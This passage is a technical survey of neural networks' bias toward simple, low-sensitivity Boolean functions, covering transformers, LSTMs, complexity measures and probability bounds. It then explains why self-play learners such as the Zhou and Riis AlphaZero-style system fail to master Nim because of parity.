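Experiments on untrained transformers show a stronger bias toward low sensitivity than the theorem guarantees. Kövér and colleagues drew 500 random transformers for each of four ways of choosing the weights and estimated their sensitivity profiles on 100-bit strings. In all four cases, the vast majority of inputs had sensitivity at or near 0. They suspect that the number of sensitivity-0 inputs grows exponentially with input length, not just polynomially. For comparison, random truth tables on long inputs have about one such input on average, and 37% have none.

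In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues compared transformers with recurrent networks, mainly LSTMs, which read the input one symbol at a time and update an internal memory. They drew weights uniformly between $-10$ and 10, or from a Gaussian with standard deviation 10, and mostly used 20-bit strings. Most of the transformers had very low average sensitivity. The LSTMs had higher sensitivity, though still below that of random functions. With the smaller weights that practitioners use to start training, both kinds of network had low sensitivity and the gap between them narrowed, so the bias isn't peculiar to transformers.

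They then trained both on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with coin-flip labels until the networks fitted every label. Sensitivity rose during training in both, but the transformers ended at a much lower value. Since the labels contain no pattern, this difference has to come from the networks and their training.

Results on real targets were less clear-cut. With 30,000 training examples, LSTMs easily learned parity on 40 bits, which suits a recurrent network because a two-state memory is enough, while transformers struggled. When the target was the parity of only 4 of the 40 bits, transformers generalised almost perfectly, even with 5% to 20% of the training labels wrong, while LSTMs memorised the training data and did no better than chance on new strings. Bhattamishra and colleagues point out that low sensitivity alone can't explain this second result. They don't know why LSTMs overfit there,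 and transformers also failed on the parity of 5 bits out of 100, which has an average sensitivity of just 5.

They report two further results that go against their hypothesis. When string lengths varied, transformers and LSTMs did about equally well on tasks similar to the sparse ones. On two film review datasets, where the task is to judge whether a review is positive, the transformers did not consistently end with lower sensitivity than the LSTMs.

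### Robustness and noisy inputs

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) reports that Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) extended the sensitivity measure to non-Boolean functions and found that lower sensitivity correlates with better robustness and flatter minima. The link to flat minima fits Hahn and Rofin's theorem, but a correlation doesn't show that low sensitivity causes robustness. In the same paper's graph-search task, a small planning problem, changing the one token that names the target changes the whole answer, but averaging sensitivity over tokens largely hides this. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) also finds average sensitivity inadequate as a measure of simplicity and proposes noise stability instead.

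The preference for low-sensitivity functions can keep transformers from learning the target when the inputs are noisy. Suppose a network sees strings in which some bits have been flipped at random, but the labels belong to the original strings. The best guess for a noisy string averages the target over the nearby strings it could have come from, which usually gives a smoother function than the target. In *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), transformers trained on such data converged to the smoother function. LSTMs also missed the target, but because they overfit.

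Transformers can still learn some sensitive tasks. *Learning Moderately Input-Sensitive Functions* (2025) cites earlier work in which they learned arithmetic and symbolic computation, including solving integrals more accurately than established mathematical software. The network writes the solution to an integral as a formula, one symbol at a time, so the theorems about a single output value don't directly apply.

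## Which measures of complexity describe the network prior

Program length alone can't describe the network prior, because parity has a very short program, yet random feed-forward networks almost never compute it. Sensitivity alone is also insufficient, because a typical random truth table is half as sensitive as parity but far less likely than parity in networks of moderate width. Parity is complex by some common measures and simple by others, so whether an optimal-action function such as the Nim expert's policy counts as complex depends on the measure.

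### Lempel-Ziv complexity

Lempel-Ziv complexity, a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, comes from a compression method that reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words. Each new word is the shortest piece that has no earlier copy in the string, counting copies that overlap it. A repetitive string gives fewer, longer words than a patternless one.

Parity on three bits has the truth table 01101001 if the inputs run from 000 to 111 in numerical order. The first two words are 0 and 1. The third begins with 1, which has already occurred, so it continues to 10. By then both 1 and 10 have occurred, so the fourth word is 100. The last symbol is left over and counts as a fifth word:

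$$0\cdot1\cdot10\cdot100\cdot1$$

The function that copies the first bit has the table 00001111, which gives three words, 0·0001·111.

Valle Pérez and colleagues count the Lempel-Ziv words in a string read forwards and backwards, average the two counts, and multiply by the base-2 logarithm of the string's length. A constant string scores just the logarithm. The truth table of three-bit parity scores 15 and that of the first-bit function scores 9, although each table is only 8 bits long. The measure is useless on strings this short and becomes informative only slowly as they grow.

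On 7 bits the table has 128 entries. Applying the same rule by hand gives 7 for a constant function, 21 for the first bit, 70 for majority and 91 for parity. A random table has around 20 words, so it scores roughly 140. Parity therefore scores about two thirds as high as a random table, which badly overstates its complexity.

The overstatement disappears on longer inputs. Parity's truth table is the start of the Thue–Morse sequence, which is built by repeatedly appending an inverted copy of the sequence so far: 0, 01, 0110, 01101001. Each additional input bit doubles the table but adds only two words, so parity on $n \ge 2$ bits has $2n-1$ words. The number of words therefore grows logarithmically with the table's length. On 20 bits, parity scores 780, while a random table scores about a million.

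The score also depends on the order in which the table lists the inputs. If we list all inputs with an even number of ones first, parity's table becomes 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, and its score falls from 91 to 21. Valle Pérez and colleagues say that the order has a negligible effect as long as it is simple, but this isn't true of parity on 128 entries.

### Probability against complexity on seven bits

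Valle Pérez and colleagues drew $10^8$ weight settings for their 7-bit network and plotted each function's frequency against its Lempel-Ziv complexity. The highest frequency at each level of complexity fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose. They dropped functions that appeared only once, because a single appearance can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-8}$ from a much smaller one.

The curve that fitted their larger sample gives the $r$-th most common function a probability of about

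$$P(r)=\frac{1}{r\,\ln N},\qquad N=2^{128},$$

where $N$ is the number of functions on 7 bits. The formula has no constants to adjust. Since $\ln N\approx 89$, the most common function should come up about 1.1% of the time and the tenth about 0.11%.

Depth had a modest effect. Networks with two hidden layers produced more high-complexity functions than networks with none, probably because networks without hidden layers can compute so few functions. Adding more than two hidden layers shifted the distribution toward lower complexity.

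Valle Pérez and colleagues repeated the comparison with other measures: how unevenly the outputs split between 0 and 1, the size of a small Boolean expression for the function, and two measures related to sensitivity. Probability fell as complexity rose under all of them. This doesn't make the measures interchangeable, because a sample of $10^8$ draws can only show functions with a probability of about $10^{-8}$ or more, and most of those are simple by any standard. The measures disagree most on parity, which is far too rare to appear because the network's degree-7 Fourier coefficient would have to outweigh each of the 127 others.

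### An upper bound on the probability

The fall in probability has a theoretical explanation. Given a description of the network and of how its weights are drawn, a program could work out the probability of every function and assign each one a code word, with shorter code words for likelier functions. A standard result of information theory allows code words of about $\log_2(1/P(f))$ bits. The description of the network plus the code word then specifies $f$, so

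$$K(f)\;\le\;\log_2\frac1{P(f)}+K(\text{network})+\text{a constant}.$$

Rearranging gives $P(f)\le 2^{-K(f)+K(\text{network})+\text{const}}$. The network's description grows only logarithmically with the number of input bits $n$, while a typical function needs about $2^n$ bits. A function with high probability must therefore have a short program.

The version for experiments replaces $K$ with a computable measure $\tilde K$, such as Lempel-Ziv complexity:

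$$P(f)\;\le\;2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on the function. Valle Pérez and colleagues list five conditions. The network must be simple to describe, many weight settings must produce the same function, there must be many possible functions, and the map from weights to functions must be nonlinear. It must also not produce mostly pseudorandom outputs, such as the digits of π, which have a short program but look complex to Lempel-Ziv. They call this last condition the least understood.

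This is only an upper bound. It limits how likely a complex function can be, but a simple function can have any probability below the limit, including zero. For example, a network with no hidden layers outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, and no choice of weights lets it compute the parity of two or more bits. Its prior probability of computing parity is therefore 0, even though a short program can compute parity. Wide ReLU networks can compute parity, but De Palma and colleagues find that the probability is exponentially small in $n$.

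*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* points out two further limits of the bound. The rigorous proof covers only true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when that complexity is large enough. The bound also doesn't show that networks are biased, since a network that computed every function with equal probability would satisfy it too. It shows only that if a network has a strong bias, the functions it favours must be simple.

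### Entropy

The same paper does prove a bias toward functions of low entropy. Entropy here measures how evenly a function's outputs split between 0 and 1. It is 0 for a constant function and 1 for a function that outputs 1 on exactly half the inputs.

The theorem concerns a network with no hidden layers and no threshold. Its input $x$ is a list of $n$ 0s and 1s, and it outputs 1 when $w\cdot x>0$. Let $T$ be the number of inputs on which it outputs 1. If positive and negative weights are equally likely, then every value of $T$ from 0 to $2^n-1$ has the same probability, $2^{-n}$.

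An example with two input bits shows why. Suppose the weights have sizes 3 and 1. With signs $(+3,+1)$ the network outputs 1 on three inputs, with $(+3,-1)$ on two, with $(-3,+1)$ on one and with $(-3,-1)$ on none. Each choice of signs gives a different $T$, and all four are equally likely. The proof shows that this holds for any sizes and any number of bits, except in cases of probability zero.

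On 7 bits, $T=0$ therefore has probability 1/128, and only one function has $T=0$, the one that always outputs 0. A truth table filled in by coin flips would be all zeros with probability $2^{-128}$. $T=64$ also has probability 1/128, but that probability is spread over many functions. Individual functions with very uneven outputs are therefore much more likely, on average, than those with balanced outputs. For wide networks, the paper proves that each additional ReLU layer lowers the average entropy, though with small random thresholds this holds only once there are enough layers.

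The effect depends partly on the encoding. If the bits are $-1$ and $+1$ instead, the network without hidden layers always gives opposite inputs opposite labels, so its outputs split evenly between the two labels. The bias then appears only in networks with hidden layers or thresholds.

Entropy can't be the whole explanation. Among the functions with $T=64$, the seven most common were the ones that copy a single input bit. This fits both program length and average sensitivity, since these functions have short programs and no evenly split function has a lower average sensitivity. Valle Pérez and colleagues also trained small networks on target functions that all had entropy 1, and the error on the full set of inputs still rose with the target's Lempel-Ziv complexity and with a sensitivity-based measure. Parity, majority on an odd number of bits and the first-bit function all have entropy 1,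 so entropy doesn't distinguish between them.

### Weight scale and the number of complex functions

Large weights put a tanh network in what physicists call the chaotic regime and weaken its preference for simple functions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the earlier work on ten-layer networks, explains why this preference can be too weak to help even when it still favours the simplest functions by a factor of about $10^{25}$.

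There are about $2^K$ functions of complexity $K$. If each has a probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, the two factors cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any complexity. Mingard and colleagues measured roughly this when the weights had standard deviation 1. If the probability falls more slowly, as $2^{-\alpha K}$ with $\alpha<1$, the total at complexity $K$ grows as $2^{(1-\alpha)K}$. With $\alpha=0.9$, the functions of complexity 128 are together about 7,000 times as likely as those of complexity 0, even though each one is far less likely. This is why the tanh networks mostly computed complex functions at standard deviation 8.

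The same pattern held for images. In tanh networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10), larger weights and more layers led to more test errors. Larger weights also made random networks more likely to compute functions with many inputs close to a change of label.

The extreme case is the 32-layer erf network of Yang and Salman, which is equally likely to compute any odd function. Parity, majority and the first-bit function on 7 bits are all odd. There are $2^{64}$ odd functions on 7 bits, so the network's prior gives each of the three the same probability, $2^{-64}$.

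### A lower bound from small networks

To show that parity is more likely than a random truth table, we need a lower bound on parity's probability, not only an upper bound. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) gives a lower bound for any function that a small network can compute. The paper calls the small network the teacher and the larger random network the student. The more of the student's weights can be arbitrary while it still computes the teacher's function, the more probable that function is.

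Suppose each weight and offset is equally likely to be any of $Q$ values, one of which is 0. Take a network with one hidden layer of width $d$, and a teacher with a hidden layer of width $d^*$. The student computes the same function if

- $d^*$ of its hidden units have the same incoming weights and offsets as the teacher's units,
- the outgoing weights of those units match too, and
- the outgoing weights of all the other hidden units are 0.

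The other units' incoming weights can take any values, because nothing they compute reaches the output. With $n$ inputs, this fixes $d^*n+d^*+d+1$ numbers, including the output's offset. The probability of the function is therefore at least

$$P(f)\;\ge\;Q^{-(d^*n+d^*+d+1)} .$$

Parity has a small teacher. Let $s$ be the number of ones in the input, and let hidden unit $j$ compute $h_j=\text{ReLU}(s-j)$ for $j=0,1,\dots,n-1$. The output is

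$$-1+2h_0-4h_1+4h_2-4h_3+\dots$$

which is $-1$ when $s$ is even and $+1$ when it is odd. For $s=3$, for instance, it is $-1+6-8+4=1$. The teacher needs only $n$ hidden units, and all its weights are small whole numbers.

The prior probabilities of all $2^{2^n}$ functions add up to 1, so their average is $2^{-2^n}$. At most one function in a thousand can have a prior probability more than a thousand times the average, so the average is a fair benchmark for the probability of a typical random truth table.

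| Input bits | Hidden width | Bits per weight | Parity, at least | Average over all functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 40 | 4 | $2^{-388}$ | $2^{-128}$ |
| 20 | 100 | 6 | $2^{-3126}$ | $2^{-1{,}048{,}576}$ |
| 100 | 1,000 | 8 | $2^{-88{,}808}$ | $2^{-1.3\times10^{30}}$ |

On 7 bits the lower bound is below the average and therefore useless, but on 20 bits it exceeds the average by a factor of more than $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$. The exponent in the lower bound grows polynomially with $n$ as long as the width does, while the exponent for a typical function doubles with each additional bit. The same lower bound applies to any policy that a small network computes, including the Nim expert's policy on the board with a heap of 2.

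The bound assumes that the activation function outputs 0 when its input is 0, and that the student has the same number of layers as the teacher and is at least as wide in each. In networks with several hidden layers, the weights from surplus units to teacher units in the next layer must also be 0, which adds many more constraints. Giving every unit its own scaling factor, as some common training methods do in effect, reduces the number of constraints, because setting a surplus unit's factor to 0 switches it off.

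Weights drawn from a continuous range never match a teacher's weights exactly. For such weights, Buzaglo and colleagues prove a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer, leaky ReLU units and no offsets. They assume a minimum angle between the inputs and the boundaries where the teacher's units switch, so that approximately correct weights are good enough. With Gaussian inputs, those angles were close to the limit of numerical precision, and the result was no better than for discrete weights.

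Width matters most here. Each surplus hidden unit reduces the lower bound by another factor of $Q$, so the bound falls below the average once the hidden layer is wider than about $2^n/\log_2Q$. The Gaussian-process calculation describes the limit of infinite width. In that limit, a ReLU network may well be less likely to produce parity than a typical random truth table. Parity puts all its weight on one Fourier coefficient, whose variance is among the smallest, while a random table spreads its weight over all the coefficients.

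Networks used in practice on 100-bit inputs have far fewer than $2^{100}$ units. At these sizes, parity is much more common than a typical random function. If the Gaussian calculation is a fair guide at ordinary widths, parity is also much rarer than insensitive functions such as a constant or the copy of one bit. No single theorem proves both comparisons for the same network, because the upper bound on parity's probability comes from infinitely wide networks and the lower bound comes from networks of bounded width.

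Buzaglo and colleagues use the lower bound to prove a result about learning. Imagine drawing weight settings at random until one fits all the training examples. If a function has prior probability $p$, then with

$$\frac{\ln(1/p)+3\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples of it, the resulting network is wrong on less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For parity on 20 bits and the network in the table, about 43,600 random examples are enough for 95% accuracy with 95% confidence. That is about 4% of the million possible inputs. But the procedure might need up to $2^{3126}$ draws to find a network that fits, so nobody could run it, and gradient descent need not end up at the same networks.

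### Low sensitivity and small circuits

Functions with low maximum sensitivity always have fairly small circuits, but small circuits can compute functions of any sensitivity. Gopalan, Nisan and colleagues (2016) proved in *Smooth Boolean Functions Are Easy* that a function on $n$ bits with maximum sensitivity $s$ has a circuit of at most $n^{O(s)}$ gates.

For the proof, suppose we know the function's value at every string within $2s$ flips of some centre. A string that is $2s+1$ flips away has $2s+1$ neighbours one step closer to the centre, and we know the value at all of them. At most $s$ of these neighbours can have a different value from the string, so the majority value is the correct one. This lets us move the centre by one flip and fill in the missing values around it. After at most $n$ such moves, the centre is the input whose value we want.

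If a function has sensitivity $s$, its values around one fixed input determine it everywhere. For 100 bits and $s=2$, this takes about 4.1 million values, compared with $2^{100}$ entries in the full table. A function that is simple to compute can still have high sensitivity. Parity on $n$ bits takes only $n-1$ exclusive-or operations, but its sensitivity is $n$.

Low *average* sensitivity gives no such guarantee. For example, suppose a function on 100 bits outputs 0 unless the first ten bits are all 1, in which case it looks up the other 90 bits in a random table. Its average sensitivity is about 0.05, but it has no small circuit. The theorem also doesn't cover typical random ReLU networks, because they have inputs at which about half of all flips change the label. So a low-sensitivity bias by itself doesn't amount to a preference for short programs.

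### Four functions under each measure

Parity scores very differently on the remaining measures that Valle Pérez and colleagues tried. To measure expression size, they write the function as an OR of ANDs, such as "($x_1$ and not $x_2$) or ($x_2$ and $x_3$)", shorten the expression with an algorithm, and count the remaining operations. An AND that omits a bit is true for inputs that differ only in that bit, and parity always gives such inputs different outputs. Each AND must therefore include all seven bits and be true for a single input, so parity needs 64 ANDs, the most any function on 7 bits can need. Its expression size depends on which operations are allowed, since parity takes only six operations with exclusive-or.

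Generalisation complexity is the fraction of single-bit changes that alter a function's output plus the fraction of two-bit changes that do. Parity scores $1+0$, since two flips always cancel, and a random truth table scores about $\tfrac12+\tfrac12$, so the two score about the same.

For Boolean functions, the critical sample ratio is the share of inputs that have at least one neighbour with a different output. It equals 1 minus the share of inputs with sensitivity 0, which are the inputs that matter in the theorem about random transformers. By this measure, the first-bit function is as complex as parity, and majority is simpler than both. The values below are exact for the first three functions and typical for a random table.

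| Measure, on 7 bits | First bit | Majority | Parity | Random table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest program | short | short | short | about as long as the table |
| Lempel-Ziv complexity | 21 | 70 | 91 | about 140 |
| Entropy | 1 | 1 | 1 | about 1 |
| ANDs in the smallest OR of ANDs | 1 | 35 | 64 | well under 64 |
| Average sensitivity | 1 | 2.19 | 7 | about 3.5 |
| Generalisation complexity | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1 | about 1 |
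| Critical sample ratio | 1 | 0.55 | 1 | about 0.99 |

Parity is simpler than a random table by the first two measures, more complex by average sensitivity and expression size, and about equal by the other three. The gaps in the first two rows become enormous on longer inputs. For networks of moderate width, the two bounds suggest an ordering with insensitive functions first, parity far behind, and random tables far behind parity. None of the sensitivity rows match this ordering. Lempel-Ziv complexity matches it on 7 bits, but largely by accident, because parity scores high as a result of the table being short.

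### How well the prior predicts training

This matters for trained networks only if training tends to find the functions that random weights favour. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* by training a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd from even handwritten digits. They trained it on 10,000 images, stopped as soon as it classified all of them correctly, and repeated this a million times from different random starting weights.

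They treated each pattern of labels on 100 test images as a function, which gives about $10^{30}$ possible functions. They compared the trained networks with a million functions drawn from the Gaussian process that approximates the network prior, conditioned on the training data. Training and sampling both put 90% of their probability on the same few dozen functions, and the two probabilities for each function usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The 913 functions that came up in both samples made up 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process draws. The average test error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the draws.

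They found similar, if sometimes looser, agreement for several variants of gradient descent, for convolutional networks classifying pictures of clothing, and for an LSTM classifying film reviews. Details such as the optimiser and batch size caused measurable but smaller differences. The neural tangent kernel, which describes very wide networks trained in tiny steps, did worse. The functions it produced accounted for only 65.8% of the training runs.

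These tests cover only functions that both methods find often, on tasks that suit the prior. Mingard and colleagues estimated that the prior gives extremely low probabilities to labellings with many errors. These probabilities are too low to check by training networks, and Mingard and colleagues only conjecture that the same holds for trained networks.

The 7-bit networks allow a wider range of targets. In their work on weight scale, Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the learned function by multiplying the prior probability of each complexity level $K$ by $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, the chance that a function with error $\varepsilon$ fits $m$ random training examples. They averaged this chance over the few most accurate functions they had found at each level. The predictions matched the trained networks' results well for three targets and several training set sizes, with both small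 and large weights.

An earlier test by Valle Pérez and colleagues comes closest to using a parity-like target. They chose a function with a Lempel-Ziv complexity of 84, not far below parity's 91, and trained on 118 of the 128 inputs. The frequency with which training found each function agreed closely with the Gaussian process prior at a weight scale of 10, but much less well at a scale of 1. They had to use the Adam optimiser or a version of gradient descent that concentrates on the examples the network currently gets wrong, because plain stochastic gradient descent could not fit the training data.

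## What trained networks do when the target is sensitive

A network trained on 118 of the 128 seven-bit inputs has only ten left to generalise to. Nim with a few more heaps leaves far more. In 2017 Joe Shipman proposed Nim, on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, as a test for programs that learn games by self-play. Mossakowski (2017), in *AI Challenge*, quotes his reason, that correct play depends on a global criterion "very sensitive to any local variation". Shipman had dozens or hundreds of heaps in mind, but when Zhou and Riis ran such a test, their learner failed at seven heaps.

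### Self-play on five, six and seven heaps

They copied the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. One network has two outputs: a policy, which gives each move a probability, and a value between $-1$ and 1, which estimates who will win. Each simulation in a tree search follows moves from the current position, favoring those that have turned out well so far and those the policy rates highly, then uses the value output to evaluate the new position it reaches. The program uses this search to play games against itself. The policy is then trained to match the share of simulations that went to each move, and the value to predict who won.

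The heaps started with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, and larger boards added a heap of 11 and then one of 13. The input had one entry per counter, 1 if it was still there and 0 if not, with $-1$ between heaps. Zhou and Riis used an LSTM because a recurrent network can in principle compute the parity of an input of any length. The LSTM had 128 memory units, and they ran 50, 60 or 100 simulations per move.

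| Heaps | Positions | Moves | Value accuracy | Positions won for the player to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 25 | about 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 36 | just over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 49 | about 50% | 93.6% |

With five heaps, the policy's highest-probability move was a winning move far more often than chance, but with seven heaps it was hardly better than a random move. The learner's rating against its earlier versions rose quickly with five heaps and slowly with six, and with seven it stalled after about 420 rounds of training.

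The last column of the table follows from the nim-sum. With five heaps, the first four have a nim-sum between 0 and 7, and exactly one size of the fifth heap cancels it, so 384 of the 3,840 positions are lost. Zhou and Riis tested their network's value output on all 3,840 and reported 90% accuracy, the same score a network would get by calling every position won. Their network had learned more than that, since it correctly rated the board after the best opening move as lost for the opponent, but the 90% alone is weak evidence that it knew the nim-sum rule.

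On seven heaps, the network's accuracy was about 50%, which Zhou and Riis call random guessing. If their 10,000 random test boards were not balanced between wins and losses, always answering "won" would have scored about 94%, so the network hadn't learned even that most boards are won. The self-play labels don't reflect that majority. The two players alternate, so about half the positions in any game belong to the eventual loser and are labeled "lost", whatever their true value. When both sides play badly, the labels are close to random, even though most boards are wins.

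### What search did with the errors

Two positions show how the policy output, the value output and the search interact. From the full five-heap board, the only winning move is to take the whole heap of 9, and the policy gave it 97.9%. Removing 2 counters from the heap of 7 leaves heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, and the winning move becomes taking 7 from the heap of 9. The policy instead gave 97.4% to taking 8 from that heap, which loses. The value output correctly rated that move as hopeless, but the search still did not find the winning move, which received only about nine of 4.2 million simulations (0.00021%). The search would have tried the winning move more often if the value output had rated the resulting position well even once, so the value output presumably misjudged that position too.

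On a six-heap board with 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10 counters, the policy's top four moves all lose, but it was less confident, giving its first choice 47.4%. The search did recover here, with the winning move getting 0.29% of the first thousand or so simulations, 53.7% of 65,536 and 99.1% of 4.2 million.

On the full seven-heap board the policy was nearly flat and every value was close to zero, which gave the search almost no guidance. The three winning moves are to take 3 from the 9, 7 from the 11 or 11 from the 13. (Zhou and Riis list the first as taking 7 from the 9, which loses.) After 4.2 million simulations the search gave the second and third moves 1.15% and 0.65%, less than the 2% each would get from an even split over all 49 moves. The game has only 645,120 positions, so a program that worked backwards from the empty board and stored every result would solve it exactly with less work than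 the search took.

In *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026), Queen Mary University of London's announcement of the journal version of the paper, Riis concludes that "impressive performance alone is not proof that a system has learned the underlying principle". That conclusion is fair, but his and Zhou's claim that the failure is due to parity is harder to establish.

### A table instead of a network, and a game without parity

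Zhou and Riis tried to isolate the cause with two more runs on five heaps. Both used self-play again, without correct labels from a teacher.

The first test replaced the network with two tables, each with one entry per position, and left everything else the same. Tables can't generalise between positions, but they also have no bias toward smooth functions. After 500 rounds of training, the table's policy was right on about 80% of positions, compared with roughly 40% for the network. The table's and the network's value estimates ended up close together.

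On five heaps, the search produces targets good enough to play well from, but the network fails to fit or generalise them. This is the paper's strongest evidence against blaming self-play itself. Here, 500 rounds of 100 games, at about 10 moves per game, produce some 500,000 positions, or 130 visits for each of the 3,840 states. The evidence doesn't carry over to seven heaps, because the same schedule gives about 800,000 visits for 645,120 states, and a table would have learned very little too.

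The second run changed the rules so that player 1 could take only from the first, third and fifth heaps and player 2 only from the other two. A player who can't move loses, so the best plan is to make one's own counters last by taking one at a time. The network learned this within ten rounds. When the heaps held 1, 3, 5, 5 and 2 counters, it gave player 1's single-counter moves a total probability of 0.93.

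The result shows that the code, the input format and the training settings can produce a good player. It is weaker evidence about parity in particular, because "take one from any heap of yours" is about as insensitive as a policy can be. A game whose best move is sensitive for a reason other than parity would have been a better control.

### Why gradients carry so little information about parity

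There is a mathematical reason to expect trouble, and it fits in a few lines with the Fourier expansion. Suppose the label $h(x)=\pm1$ is the parity of some subset $S$ of $n$ random bits. Any loss that compares a prediction with such a label can be written as $A(x)+B(x)\,h(x)$, where $A$ and $B$ depend on the network and not on the label. The only part of the gradient that depends on $S$ is therefore

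$$\mathbb E_x\!\left[\frac{\partial B(x)}{\partial w}\,h(x)\right],$$

and this is the Fourier coefficient, at $S$, of a function $g=\partial B/\partial w$ that the network's current weights determine. The squared coefficients of $g$ over all $2^n$ subsets add up to $\mathbb E[g^2]$. On average, then, each is only $\mathbb E[g^2]/2^n$.

With 30 bits, the part of the gradient that distinguishes one parity from another is typically $2^{-15}$, or 0.003%, of the size of $g$. With a batch of 128 examples, the sampling error in the gradient is about 9% of the size of $g$, some 3,000 times larger than that part. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhou and Riis, 2023) summarises the general proof by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues and reports that, in their experiments, a feed-forward network did no better than guessing once the strings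 reached 30 bits.

The argument averages over all subsets, so it can't rule out that an architecture happens to suit one of them. A recurrent network naturally suits the parity of all the bits, which is how LSTMs could learn it on 40 bits, as reported above, while a feed-forward network makes no progress on it.

It also assumes that the bits are evenly random. If most of them are 0, single bits do correlate with parity. For example, if 20 bits are each 1 with probability 1/40, the correlation between any one bit and the parity of all 20 is about 0.13, compared with 0 for evenly random bits. A network can learn from these correlations first and then move on to denser strings. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (2023) proves theorems about training on sparse inputs first, for a network with at least one more hidden unit than the parity has bits.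 The theorems assume layer-by-layer training and a special loss, so they show what a well-chosen schedule can do but don't describe ordinary training.

Self-play in Nim provides something like this schedule for free, because boards empty out as a game goes on. It clearly wasn't enough.

### Noisy labels, encoding and size

Wrong labels are the first alternative explanation. In their parity experiments, Zhou and Riis imitated self-play without a game by training an LSTM on strings with a random number of nonzero entries. They trained for up to 7.5 million steps, with ten random seeds for each length from 20 to 100. Even with correct labels, more runs failed as the strings got longer. At length 100, having more than 5% of the labels wrong impaired learning.

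Flipping 5% of the labels at random shrinks the useful part of the gradient by only 10%, so by the argument above it shouldn't matter much. It does matter, probably because training at length 100 is already close to failing. Early self-play is much noisier than 5%, because both players move at random. This noise could easily cause some of the collapse on seven heaps.

In *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, Riis (2024) removed the noise. He generated a million positions with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters and labelled each with all its winning moves. He wrote the heap sizes in binary so that the network did not have to count. A feed-forward network with two hidden layers of 256 units trained on 800,000 of these positions for 200 passes. On new positions it chose a winning move about 8% of the time, from the first checkpoint to the last. A winning move must cancel the nim-sum,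 which has 15 possible nonzero values, so guessing succeeds about 6.7% of the time.

So a network of that kind fails even with clean labels and binary notation. A second network in the same experiment succeeded. It saw both the current board and the board before the opponent's last move, which always had nim-sum zero. If the opponent changed one heap from $a$ to $b$, the nim-sum of the current board is the nim-sum of $a$ and $b$, which can be computed without the other 19 heaps. The network then only has to find a heap where the same change is a legal move.

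This network reached 54% accuracy after 23 passes, 99% after 67 and almost 100% by the end. In nearly all its mistakes at the 54% stage, it got the top three bits of the change right and the lowest bit wrong. Riis doesn't know why training went in that order.

The two-board network hasn't learned the nim-sum. If the earlier board had a nonzero nim-sum, copying the opponent's change would restore that value, so the network can only keep a position that is already won. The comparison is still informative because both networks had the same boards and labels and differed only in how much parity they had left to compute. However, it comes from a single run by one of the two people who made the original claim.

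None of these experiments properly tests the effect of network size. Zhou and Riis found that adding LSTM layers made training unstable, and Riis used only one width. With $2^{80}$ possible boards, a larger feed-forward network probably wouldn't help unless it could learn the pattern, but none of these papers tested one.

Could the networks at least represent the right policy? For small boards, yes. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, had a language model write out every weight of a feed-forward network from the rules of a game, with no training at all. The Nim network plays perfectly on every reachable position and needs no list of exceptions. Networks written the same way for two chess endings spotted an immediate checkmate 84.9% and 100% of the time, but in full play against a resisting opponent their success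 fell to 0.57% and 9.13%. (Tables of every position would make them exact. They would also be enormous.)

Hand-written networks play Nim perfectly but play simple chess endings very badly. Training has great difficulty finding the compact weights that exist for Nim, but it finds very good weights for chess, where no one can write compact ones by hand.

### Parities that gradient descent does learn

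Networks do much better when only a few of the bits matter. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Boaz Barak and colleagues trained a range of networks to compute the parity of $k$ unknown bits out of $n$. The networks succeeded, and the number of steps they needed grew roughly as $n$ raised to a power proportional to $k$. This is close to the best that any statistical method of this kind can do.

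The loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues show that the network was making progress during the flat period rather than searching at random. The gradient is slightly larger for the weights attached to the relevant bits, and these weights grow steadily long before the predictions improve.

By the coefficient argument, fixing $k$ leaves only $\binom nk$ candidates instead of $2^n$, so the useful part of the gradient can be roughly as large as $1/\sqrt{\binom nk}$ of the whole. That is about 1/300 for 4 bits out of 40 and 1/8,700 for 5 out of 100. In the experiments by Bhattamishra and colleagues described above, transformers learned the first target but not the second. Average sensitivity hardly distinguishes the two targets, since it is low for both, at 4 and 5.

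Nim's win/loss function is at the bad end of this scale even though its average sensitivity is modest. With $m$ heaps of up to 7 counters, all of its Fourier weight is at degrees 0, $m$, $2m$ and $3m$, so apart from the constant term it has no simple component for a network to learn first. A network could begin to learn a function with the same average sensitivity if some of the function's weight were at degree 1 or 2. Low-degree weight seems to be a more important difference between Nim and the games that AlphaZero mastered than average sensitivity is.

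### Chess without search

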